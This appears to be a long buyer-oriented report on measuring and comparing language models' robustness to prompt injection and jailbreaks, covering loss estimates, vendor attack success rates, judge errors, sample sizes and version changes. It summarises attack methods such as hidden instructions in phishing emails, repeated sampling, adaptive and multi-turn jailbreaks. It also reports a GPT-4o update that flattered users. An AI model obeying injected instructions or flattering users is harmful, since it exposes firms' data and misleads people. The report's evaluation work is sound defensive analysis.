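That is $160 per employee. If staff time costs $60 an hour, the weak model would have to save each person about 40 seconds per working day to cover that. Any noticeable difference in summary quality could easily outweigh the difference in robustness.

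The result is very different if one message in 1,000 is hostile. Both losses rise a hundredfold, and the weak model would have to save each person more than an hour a day. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Illustrative case | Loss at 0.5% | Loss at 8.5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2,000 | $34,000 | $32,000 |
| One message in 1,000 is hostile | $200,000 | $3,400,000 | $3,200,000 |
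| Outer controls miss 1% instead of 20% | $100 | $1,700 | $1,600 |
| Damage is $5.89 million per success | $58,900 | $1,001,300 | $942,400 |

A firm that knows the price difference between two models can also work out how common hostile messages must be to justify buying the more robust one. If the weak model saved $100,000 a year and did the work equally well, the robust one would be worth buying only if more than about one message in 32,000 were hostile.

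The same comparison can include refusals and outages. Suppose staff make 100,000 legitimate requests a year and each wrongful refusal wastes five minutes, or $5. The robust model would lose its $32,000 advantage if it wrongly refused an extra 6.4% of those requests. An eighteen-day suspension covers about 13 working days. If the assistant saves each person ten minutes a day, losing it for that long would cost about $26,000. That is a lot compared with $32,000, though a firm would hardly expect a suspension every year.

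Expected losses don't show how unevenly the damage arrives. In the starting case, an attack would succeed about once in six years with the weak model and once in a century with the robust one. A large company can absorb a $200,000 loss every six years, but a small one might not survive the first. The small company could therefore sensibly pay more than $32,000 to avoid the risk, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

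### How much anyone knows about the inputs

The firm can count its own documents, but the other four inputs are much less certain. The share of documents that are hostile affects the result most because its plausible values vary so widely.

The best counts come from the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. This is close to the one in 100,000 in the starting case. But most of the instructions came from the sites' own operators, and many tried to make an AI system produce nonsense or stop it from copying the site. Including results from two other search services, the paper counts 15,387 injections, of which only 13 tried to extract secrets or hidden instructions.

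Those 13 were on 10 of the 11,722 affected pages. If such attempts were equally rare across the main web sample, they would appear on about one page in 145 million, and the robust model's advantage in the example would shrink to about $22 a year. That figure is surely too low for an email assistant, because the search relied on known phrases and would have missed attacks with unusual wording, and because a thief has more reason to email a firm directly than to wait for its assistant to visit a web page.

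Google found a similar mixture of pranks, search-engine manipulation and experiments when it scanned the public web, with few sophisticated attacks. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would take about four years to rise a hundredfold, but Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more useful targets.

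Attackers do use email for prompt injection. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, an article for the email-industry site SMTPedia, reports that Microsoft's Defender software caught almost 10,000 prompt-injection attempts in four weeks. Microsoft counted 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026, according to KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026*. At those rates, there was roughly one detected injection for every 230,000 phishing emails, although the two counts come from different periods and may cover different customers.

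The frequency of these attacks could rise quickly, because an attacker who is already sending phishing emails can add a hidden instruction with almost no extra effort. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. Some organisations also attract far more attention from attackers than average. A law firm working on a secret takeover should consider who wants its files, regardless of what share of the world's email is hostile.

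Researchers have better measurements of attack success rates than of the other inputs, but most come from skilled people competing for prizes. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise web pages containing injections of the kind they had found. The models complied with the injections in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure. If ordinary attackers succeeded a tenth as often as in the example, the difference between its two models would fall to $3,200.

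Nobody has a good general figure for the share of successful attacks that controls outside the model miss. For customers on certain business plans, Microsoft now quarantines emails that it identifies as prompt injections before AI tools can process them. This protects those customers whichever model they use. But the number of attacks a filter caught doesn't show how many got past it, and the model's robustness matters for the ones that did.

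The data on damage is also thin. In IBM's study, security incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, nearly thirty times the $200,000 in the starting case. The average covers only organisations that had a breach, so it leaves out attacks that leaked one unimportant file or that nobody noticed. It also rests on at most about 125 organisations, the fifth of the sample with any AI-related breach. The $5.89 million figure could serve as a bad case, but not as the typical cost of a model obeying one malicious email. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that incidents involving AI models and applications rose from 13% to 21% in IBM's data within a year, so better figures may follow.

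A firm can use the calculation to see which facts would change its decision, even though the inputs are too uncertain to put a precise value on robustness. If the robust model is justified only when at least one message in 500 is hostile, the firm can probably end its analysis there. But if one in 50,000 is enough, the firm has good reason to examine its own email and test its outer controls before choosing.

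### Pass mark or weighted score

A buyer that only requires a minimum level of robustness can choose a different model from a buyer that counts robustness towards a total score. Suppose three models have results from the same injection test. The second buyer starts each model's robustness score at 100 and subtracts ten points for every percentage point of attack success, down to a minimum of zero. Robustness then counts for 30% of the total.

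| Model | Capability and cost | Attack success rate | Robustness score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 12% | 0 | 66.5 |
| B | 90 | 4% | 60 | 81.0 |
| C | 80 | 0.5% | 95 | 84.5 |

A buyer that ignored robustness would choose A. One that set a pass mark of 5% would rule out A and choose B on capability and cost. One that used the weighted score would choose C.

If robustness made up only 5% of the weighted score here, A would win despite being the easiest to hijack, whereas the pass mark excludes it. But under a pass mark, C gets no credit for being much harder to attack than B. A model at 4.9% would also pass while one at 5.1% would fail, a difference too small for most tests to measure reliably.

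Weighted scores depend on choices that can look like technical details. If the buyer deducted five points instead of ten for each percentage point of attack success, B would beat C by 87 to 85.25, with the same test results and 30% weight. A buyer should fix the scale before it sees the bids, because it may otherwise be tempted to pick one that favours the model it already likes.

It may be better to convert the difference into money. Under the starting assumptions, moving from B's 4% to C's 0.5% would save the firm with the email assistant $14,000 a year. If B's better work and lower price are worth more than that, the firm should choose B. If one message in 1,000 were hostile, the saving would be $1.4 million and C would almost certainly be the better purchase. The buyer could also set a pass mark to exclude models so weak that a single determined attacker would probably succeed.

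Buyers often don't have to give up capability to get robustness. Capability and robustness are only loosely related across developers, but in the Arena the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, was also Anthropic's largest. In the starting case, its robustness advantage over the smaller Haiku 4.5 is worth $3,200 a year. A firm that needs the larger model for its work gets the extra protection anyway. A firm whose summaries are just as good with the smaller model would have little reason to pay much more for robustness alone.

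## Can attack success rates from different vendors be compared?

Attack success rates from different vendors' system cards usually can't be compared, because each vendor chooses its own attacks, sets the number of attempts the attacker gets and defines success in its own way. These choices can change a rate by more than switching models would. To apply a pass mark, calculate a weighted score or estimate losses, an organisation needs rates that measure the same thing for each model.

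Attack success rates for one model can vary widely even within a single system card. According to SuperAlign's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, attacks on an agent that operated a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. No attack succeeded in a coding test, so a salesperson and a competitor could truthfully quote rates as different as 0% and 78.6% for this model.

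### What vendors report

The table shows some results a buyer might collect for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the model's system card. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and OpenAI published the one for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model and test | Attacks | Result | What the result counts |
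|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, injections while coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Successful attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injections | From OpenAI's automated attacker | 3.77% | Successful attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injections by the user | From OpenAI's automated attacker | About 0.05% | Successful attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks for help with hacking | OpenAI's own set | 91.5% | Requests refused |

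Fable 5's attack success rate of 0.41% is about a ninth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77%, but the two figures don't show which model would better protect the firm's email assistant. Anthropic's figure covers only coding, while OpenAI averaged its results across several test environments. The attackers also differed. OpenAI used GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, which Sol may have practised against in training.

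OpenAI's own test and an outside benchmark ranked two OpenAI models in opposite order, so a buyer relying on one test would choose a different model from a buyer relying on the other. In OpenAI's test, indirect injections succeeded less often against GPT-5.6 Luna (2.94%) than against Sol (3.77%). In Gray Swan's July benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 43.9% for Luna and 20.0% for Sol.

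Rates also change between cards from the same vendor. In June, Anthropic's coding test gave a rate of 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied. The September rate for Fable 5.1 was 9.26%, and it came entirely from attacks on Opus 4.8. This implies a rate of almost 10% for Opus 4.8, nearly five times the June figure. New attacks or different settings probably explain most of the increase.

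The jailbreak results are no easier to compare. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate could be lower than the remaining 8.5%, because a model can fail to refuse and still give an answer that is no use to a hacker. Anthropic instead reported finding no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Both results are encouraging, but a buyer can't use them to rank the models.

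A buyer also has to check what the vendor tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on a test of command-line work because of its cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks were unrelated to hacking. In June, Anthropic applied Mythos 5's results on attacks against agents to Fable 5 "by extension". That seems reasonable for two products with the same weights, but not when the safeguards pass work to another model, as they did in September.

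Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November versions, too, as one underlying model. Their system card has a section on prompt injection, listed in Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A buyer of Fable should check that section for results Anthropic obtained on Fable itself.

The vendor's instructions to the model can also affect results. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, than when developers connected to the model without any. A company that builds its own chatbot on Opus 5 may therefore not get the website's results.

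Google DeepMind has mainly compared Gemini with earlier versions of itself. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that the company runs continuously against past, current and future versions. Improvement over earlier models is good news for existing Gemini customers, but without absolute rates buyers cannot compare it with OpenAI's 3.77%. Google DeepMind puts its full evaluation results in safety reports and only summarises them in model cards, so a buyer should read both.

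With an open-weight model, the buyer needs to know whether the developer tested the weights alone or its own hosted version, which may have filters that don't come with the download.

### Measuring the same quantity

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each test measures it accurately. They use the analogy of a drug trial, where comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not be meaningful, however many patients took part.

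To define an attack success rate, testers have to specify what counts as success, which goals the attacks should represent, and what the attacker knows and can do. Many studies skip this step. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of the rate were often ambiguous and that the released code often omitted the calculation.

Researchers in one study claimed that their new jailbreak was far more effective than an established one. It succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an early open-weight model, compared with 31% for the older method. But the older method produced one answer per request, while the new one produced 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model then picked the one most likely to count as a success.

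If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup> ≈ 98%

An attack that almost never works on a single try can therefore appear to succeed almost every time. The new jailbreak may have been better, but comparing 89% with 31% couldn't show that.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, taking 49 answers to each request under every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the settings made the answers more varied. Most of the increase came from taking many varied answers and counting the best, whereas the original researchers had concluded that some settings made the models more vulnerable.

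In another experiment, repeating requests without any jailbreak worked surprisingly well. The team put 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and took 50 answers to each, using a setting that produced very varied text. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had succeeded for 88% on the same model, with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the small gap means little, but much of that jailbreak's success may have come from the repeated tries.

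Buyers can't safely use the same formula to convert a rate per attempt into a rate for 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would convert OpenAI's 3.77% into about 44%, but Gray Swan measured 20.0%. For Luna, it would convert 2.94% into about 36%, but Gray Swan measured 43.9%. The formula treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, and it can't correct for differences in attacks and tasks.

The requests in a jailbreak test also have to be harmful. In the study of 17 jailbreaks, the 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers harmless requests would do badly on such a test, so a buyer worried about needless refusals could reject the model it wanted.

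### When the judge makes mistakes

Two vendors could use the same attacks and number of attempts and still get misleading rates, because the judge may make different mistakes with different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed exactly half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but its verdicts give a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. The table shows how this can happen with 1,000 responses from each system.

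| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses that the judge catches | 380 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful | 80 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Correct decisions | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

A buyer would conclude that System A was safer, although the two systems are equally unsafe. The buyer couldn't detect this error from a vendor's assurance that its judge is 80% accurate, because the overall accuracy is the same for both systems.

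Researchers testing Claude 2.1 found that two automated judges often misclassified its unusual style of safe response as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. The AI judges in Riegler and colleagues' jailbreak experiment also made both models look worse than they were, and the error was much larger for Claude Sonnet 4 than for GPT-4o.

Prompt-injection tests can often avoid this problem by having a program check the agent's actions, but they still need a judge for vaguer goals, such as producing a misleading summary.

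Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each model. A buyer with access to the records could also read, say, 50 apparent successes and 50 apparent failures for each candidate. This would take a day or two and might keep the buyer from choosing a model because of a judge's mistakes.

### What a clean result proves

If a vendor tries 520 jailbreak prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench benchmark, and none works, the true failure rate could still be above zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate how high it could plausibly be. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a company that sells security testing, but anyone can check the calculation.

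If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that it passes n independent prompts is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With 520 prompts and a failure rate of 0.57%, that chance is 5%. If a model passes all 520 prompts, we can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. A quick way to approximate this limit is to divide three by the number of prompts.

By the same calculation, a buyer with a pass mark of 5% needs only 59 attacks without a success to be 95% confident that a model passes. For a pass mark of 1%, it needs 299.

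Kaur argues that safety benchmarks can be very informative about common failures, although some critics consider them close to worthless. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time. Passing all 520 also shifts the odds between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% one by a factor of nearly 14 in favour of the lower rate. In this case, passing every prompt is stronger evidence than a single failure would be.

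The benchmark is much less useful for detecting rare failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 95% of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the model lacks such a weakness. A buyer that could be ruined by a single failure needs more evidence than a clean score on a benchmark of this size.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than putting a limit on one model's failure rate. A standard approximation for the number of attacks needed per model is

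n ≈ 6.18 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two true rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of declaring the suspected weaker model worse when the two are equal. Kaur gives 3,679 prompts per model for telling 1% from 0.5%. The other rows apply the formula to rates from the Arena and from the illustrative pass-mark example.

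| True rates | Attacks needed per model |
|---|---|
| 8.5% and 0.5% | About 80 |
| 4% and 0.5% | About 220 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 3,679 |
| 5.1% and 4.9% | About 147,000 |

The formula is rough when it predicts very few successes, so a careful buyer would run more than 80 attacks in the first case. A firm could do that in an afternoon, and the results would usually be enough to distinguish the strongest and weakest models in the Arena. But no ordinary buyer could distinguish a model just below a 5% pass mark from one just above it. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 1% and 0.5% is only about 23%.

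These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent, but testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a very large test advertised by a vendor may contain only a few dozen distinct ideas. A model that resists one version of a fake invoice will probably resist the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how similar the results within a template are. With 25 prompts per template and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

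Adaptive attacks need to be counted differently. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, because the attempts depend on one another. A second trial would need another expert, or at least a fresh start. A vendor who counts all hundred attempts as separate trials makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Even so, one good attack campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. But a campaign that also breaks 85% of acceptable models would provide very little evidence, despite its high success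 rate. To find out how well a campaign distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones, a vendor would have to try it on models already known to be strong or weak.

Vendors seldom publish enough to make these calculations. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%), but the testers had collected five responses to each prompt. The rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, can't be worked out from the card. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents described how far the results depended on one another.

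Larger samples also can't make up for testing the wrong kind of attack. AdvBench contains direct requests for harmful material, so even a perfect score on it wouldn't help the firm choose a model for its email assistant.

### How hard the attacker tried

An attack success rate can depend heavily on how much effort goes into designing the attacks. In tests published in January 2025, CAISI ran the AgentDojo benchmark on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most robust models at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then designed attacks for this particular model, developing them on some of the benchmark's office tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings.

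Both results came from the same model. A vendor who ran only the old attacks could honestly have published 11%, and a rival with a weaker model and a less thorough red team might have published an even lower rate.

CAISI also repeated attacks with five goals 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded far more often for some goals than for others. For a firm worried about stolen files, the success rate for file theft matters more than the average.

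The Hacker News (2025) reported that adaptive attacks had also made baseline defences for Google's Gemini ineffective. Google DeepMind concluded that robustness to indirect prompt injection would require defences at every layer, from the model to the hardware that runs it. If a vendor reports a near-zero attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks, a buyer should ask what the rate was when attackers knew about the defence and had time to work around it.

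Attack success rates for chatbots also depend on whether the attacker can hold a conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, which sells AI security products, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could reword a refused request, adopt a role or split the request into steps. The table shows six of the results.

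| Model | Single-prompt attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A buyer looking only at single-prompt results would prefer Gemini 3 Pro to Nova 2 Lite, but in the multi-turn test Gemini was one of the weakest models and Nova was the strongest. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 performed almost equally in the single-prompt test, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Opus 4.5. Turning reasoning on halved the multi-turn attack success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast, so two customers using the same model with different reasoning settings could have very different protection.

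Multi-turn attacks on Nova succeeded less often than single-turn attacks, which is odd. An attacker who can hold a conversation can begin with any single prompt, so extra turns shouldn't make attacks less successful. The two tests probably differed in other ways, such as the requests they used or how they counted attempts. The gap between the two columns is therefore a poor measure of the effect of conversation, though Conley and Chang use it as one when they recommend a review of any model with a gap above 15 points. Comparing models within each column is more reasonable, since they all faced the same kind of test.

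Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would have, and chose many prompts because they were likely to succeed. Their attack success rates therefore don't predict how often a real chatbot would fail. They also used success labels from Cisco's earlier testing without rechecking them, so if the judge's errors differed between models, this could have affected the models' ranking.

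Plushcap summarises an assessment with Promptfoo, an automated testing tool, in which multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 78.5% of the time, compared with 23.50% in Cisco's multi-turn test of the same model. The results for simpler attacks were close, with a baseline of 4.3% in the Promptfoo assessment and 4.74% for Cisco's single prompts. A buyer therefore can't assume that two multi-turn rates are comparable, because "multi-turn" describes a broad type of test.

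The car dealer with a public chatbot should pay close attention to multi-turn results, because a customer can keep arguing. They matter less to the firm with the email assistant, because a stranger usually can't see the assistant's replies.

### Ratings of safety policies

Buyers who find attack results confusing may prefer a simple grade for each developer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

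These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so they shouldn't count as evidence of a model's robustness. Stelling and colleagues didn't attack any models, and they warn that a company's practice may differ from its documents. The policies also concern dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so a company could score well and still sell a model that forwards contracts to strangers.

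They can still help a buyer decide how far to rely on a vendor's assurances. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and many policies use phrases such as "as appropriate" that leave the company free to decide later. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. A buyer that depends on regular attack testing should therefore get a commitment to that testing written into its contract.

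### What to ask before comparing two figures

A buyer with rates from two vendors should ask each of them for the following:

- the exact model, version and settings, including any safeguards and any other model that may answer in its place
- who designed the attacks, and whether the vendor had trained the model on them or on similar ones
- how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the attacker could adapt to the responses
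- the numerator and denominator as whole numbers, with an explanation of what each one counts
- the number of separate templates or campaigns behind the total
- who or what judged success, and how often the judge was wrong about this model
- separate results for each type of attack and each goal

If the answers differ on any of the first three points, the rates probably measure different things. Different sample sizes matter less, because the buyer can allow for them by calculating how uncertain each rate is. If a vendor can't say what it counted in the denominator, its rate shouldn't go into a scoring table.

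A buyer can still compare two models from one vendor if the vendor ran the same test on both, as OpenAI did in its jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. However, a vendor may have trained its newer model with that test in mind. A buyer can also use a detailed account of failures to decide which of its own tasks to test first.

A buyer choosing between vendors needs results from one tester who attacked all the candidates with the same goals, number of attempts and definition of success. The Arena did this for prompt injection, and Cisco did it separately for single prompts and conversations. Shared rules don't remove every bias. An attacker trained mainly on Claude models, such as the one the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns about, may be less effective against others, and a judge can misread one model's responses more often than another's.

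The firm with the email assistant could run a modest test of this kind itself. It could test each candidate model on the same 220 hostile emails, using the settings and safeguards it plans to use in practice. The emails should draw on as many different ideas as possible. This would usually be enough to distinguish a model that obeys 4% of the emails from one that obeys 0.5%. If the two rates differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point, the firm should treat the models as equal and choose on other grounds.

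## Does a test result still hold after the model changes?

A test result applies to the system that the testers attacked, and a provider can change much of that system without renaming it. Even pinning a version usually fixes only the model itself, so the provider can still change its filters and the software that runs it. The firm with the email assistant could choose a model that obeyed one hostile email in 220 in tests, and six months later be easier to attack without knowing it, because the model's name had stayed the same.

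### What can change under one name

The table lists six kinds of change and whether each can happen to a pinned Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*.

| What changes | Example | Can it change under a pinned Claude version? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further | No |
| Hidden instructions | The provider adds text before the user's message | No specific promise |
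| System-level safeguards | The provider replaces a filter | Yes |
| Numerical precision | The provider stores the weights with fewer digits to save money | No specific promise |
| Serving software | The provider changes how the software picks each word | Yes |
| Routing | The provider sends some requests elsewhere | Yes |

Anthropic also promises to keep a pinned model's "configuration" the same, which may cover precision. Routing can greatly affect robustness, as it did when a filter passed Claude Fable 5.1's work to a weaker, older model.

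Providers can also change how long a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI adjusts this setting in ChatGPT as its models evolve. Reasoning made Claude Opus 5 much harder to hijack when it operated a computer, so a buyer should treat a change in this setting as a possible change in robustness.

Even the date in a model's hidden prompt can affect which attacks work. Many open-weight models come with software that inserts today's date before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) reran 786 jailbreaks that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, changing only the date. All 786 worked again on the original date, but only 68% to 85% worked on each of eight other dates between 2024 and 2026.

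The model wasn't necessarily safer on the other dates. Zahran and colleagues reran only the attacks that had succeeded, and some that had failed on the original date might have worked on another. A firm that re-tests a model with only the attacks that once worked will therefore tend to see an improvement even if there is none. It should also rerun the attacks that failed.

### What providers promise about versions

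Anthropic makes the most explicit promise. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each model ID has referred permanently to one set of weights, and Anthropic releases any update under a new ID. But it warns that changes to the surrounding software occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". For a buyer worried about attacks, a changed filter could make more than a minor difference. Safeguards made Claude Opus 4.6 noticeably harder to attack, for example, and using a fixed model ID wouldn't stop Anthropic from altering them.

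Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models and others through its cloud service, fixes the weights of generally available models and says that its security patches don't affect their outputs. Google says only that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". OpenAI sells dated versions but also offers the name chat-latest, which it regularly points to a newer model. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

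| Provider | Name or setting that keeps one version | Name or setting that moves to new versions | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | chat-latest | At least 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones, sometimes 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | Every model ID since Claude 4.6 | Short names for some older models | At least 60 days |
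| Google | Stable names, such as gemini-3.5-flash | Names such as gemini-flash-latest, with 2 weeks' notice | At least 2 weeks for previews |
| Microsoft | Opting out of automatic upgrades | Automatic upgrades, with 2 weeks' notice of a new default | At least 60 days; models last 18 months |

On its cloud platform, Google announces a stable model's retirement date after releasing the next stable version. It stops accepting new users for the old model a month before that date.

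A pinned model version therefore expires, sometimes soon after buyers get good evidence about it. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in the Arena results published in March 2026. In November, Anthropic gave customers 60 days' notice that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027, according to its *Model deprecations*. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they host. On OpenAI's list, GPT-4.1 has three months' notice, from October to January, so customers should check the dates as well as the general policy. OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to retire a model faster for security or compliance reasons.

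Buyers also need to know what happens on the retirement date. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it upgraded customers on its regional "Standard" service to GPT-5.1, which that service had not offered before. Customers can opt out of such upgrades, but then their software stops working when the old model retires. For an assistant that can send email, an outage may be better than an untested model. Buyers could avoid both by testing the replacement on Microsoft's global service, where it usually appears about 90 days earlier. Government agencies have less time, because Microsoft's government clouds typically offer one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap.

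Buyers of finished products may be unable to pin a model version. In January 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models.

### Changes in behaviour and changes in robustness

Most of the well-known cases of models changing after release concern ordinary behaviour rather than adversarial robustness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. A model that is keener to please might be easier to jailbreak, but how much it flatters users is not a measure of how easily it can be jailbroken.

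Faults can also change a model's answers even if its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes software faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, but the share on Amazon's cloud service never exceeded 0.18%. Two customers using the same model through different sellers could therefore have had very different service. It isn't clear whether the faults also made attacks easier.

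Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, measured both kinds of change by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, now of historical interest only. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because it had started adding formatting marks around the code. With those marks removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

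Chen and colleagues also applied a popular jailbreak to 100 sensitive questions. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 100% to 96%. GPT-4 had become much better at resisting this attack, but a buyer who noticed only the worse arithmetic and the broken code might have guessed that it had become less robust. The jailbreak was the best known on the internet at the time, so OpenAI may have trained specifically against it.

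*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the clearest recent case of robustness getting worse. Automated attackers tried to get three Claude models to fulfil 7,826 harmful requests, using two methods on each request. In one, the attacker repeatedly rewrote its prompt in response to the model's answers, and in the other, it made a single attempt to persuade the model. An attack counted as a success if at least four of five AI judges found the answer harmful.

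| Success rate by attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One attempt at persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5 was a clear improvement on Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase in successful attacks, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Fable 5.1 also answered more of the prompts, 76% compared with 56% for Fable 5. This explains much of the difference under repeated rewriting, but hardly any of it for persuasion. Robustness improved in one area, child-safety requests, where the success rate of repeated rewriting fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

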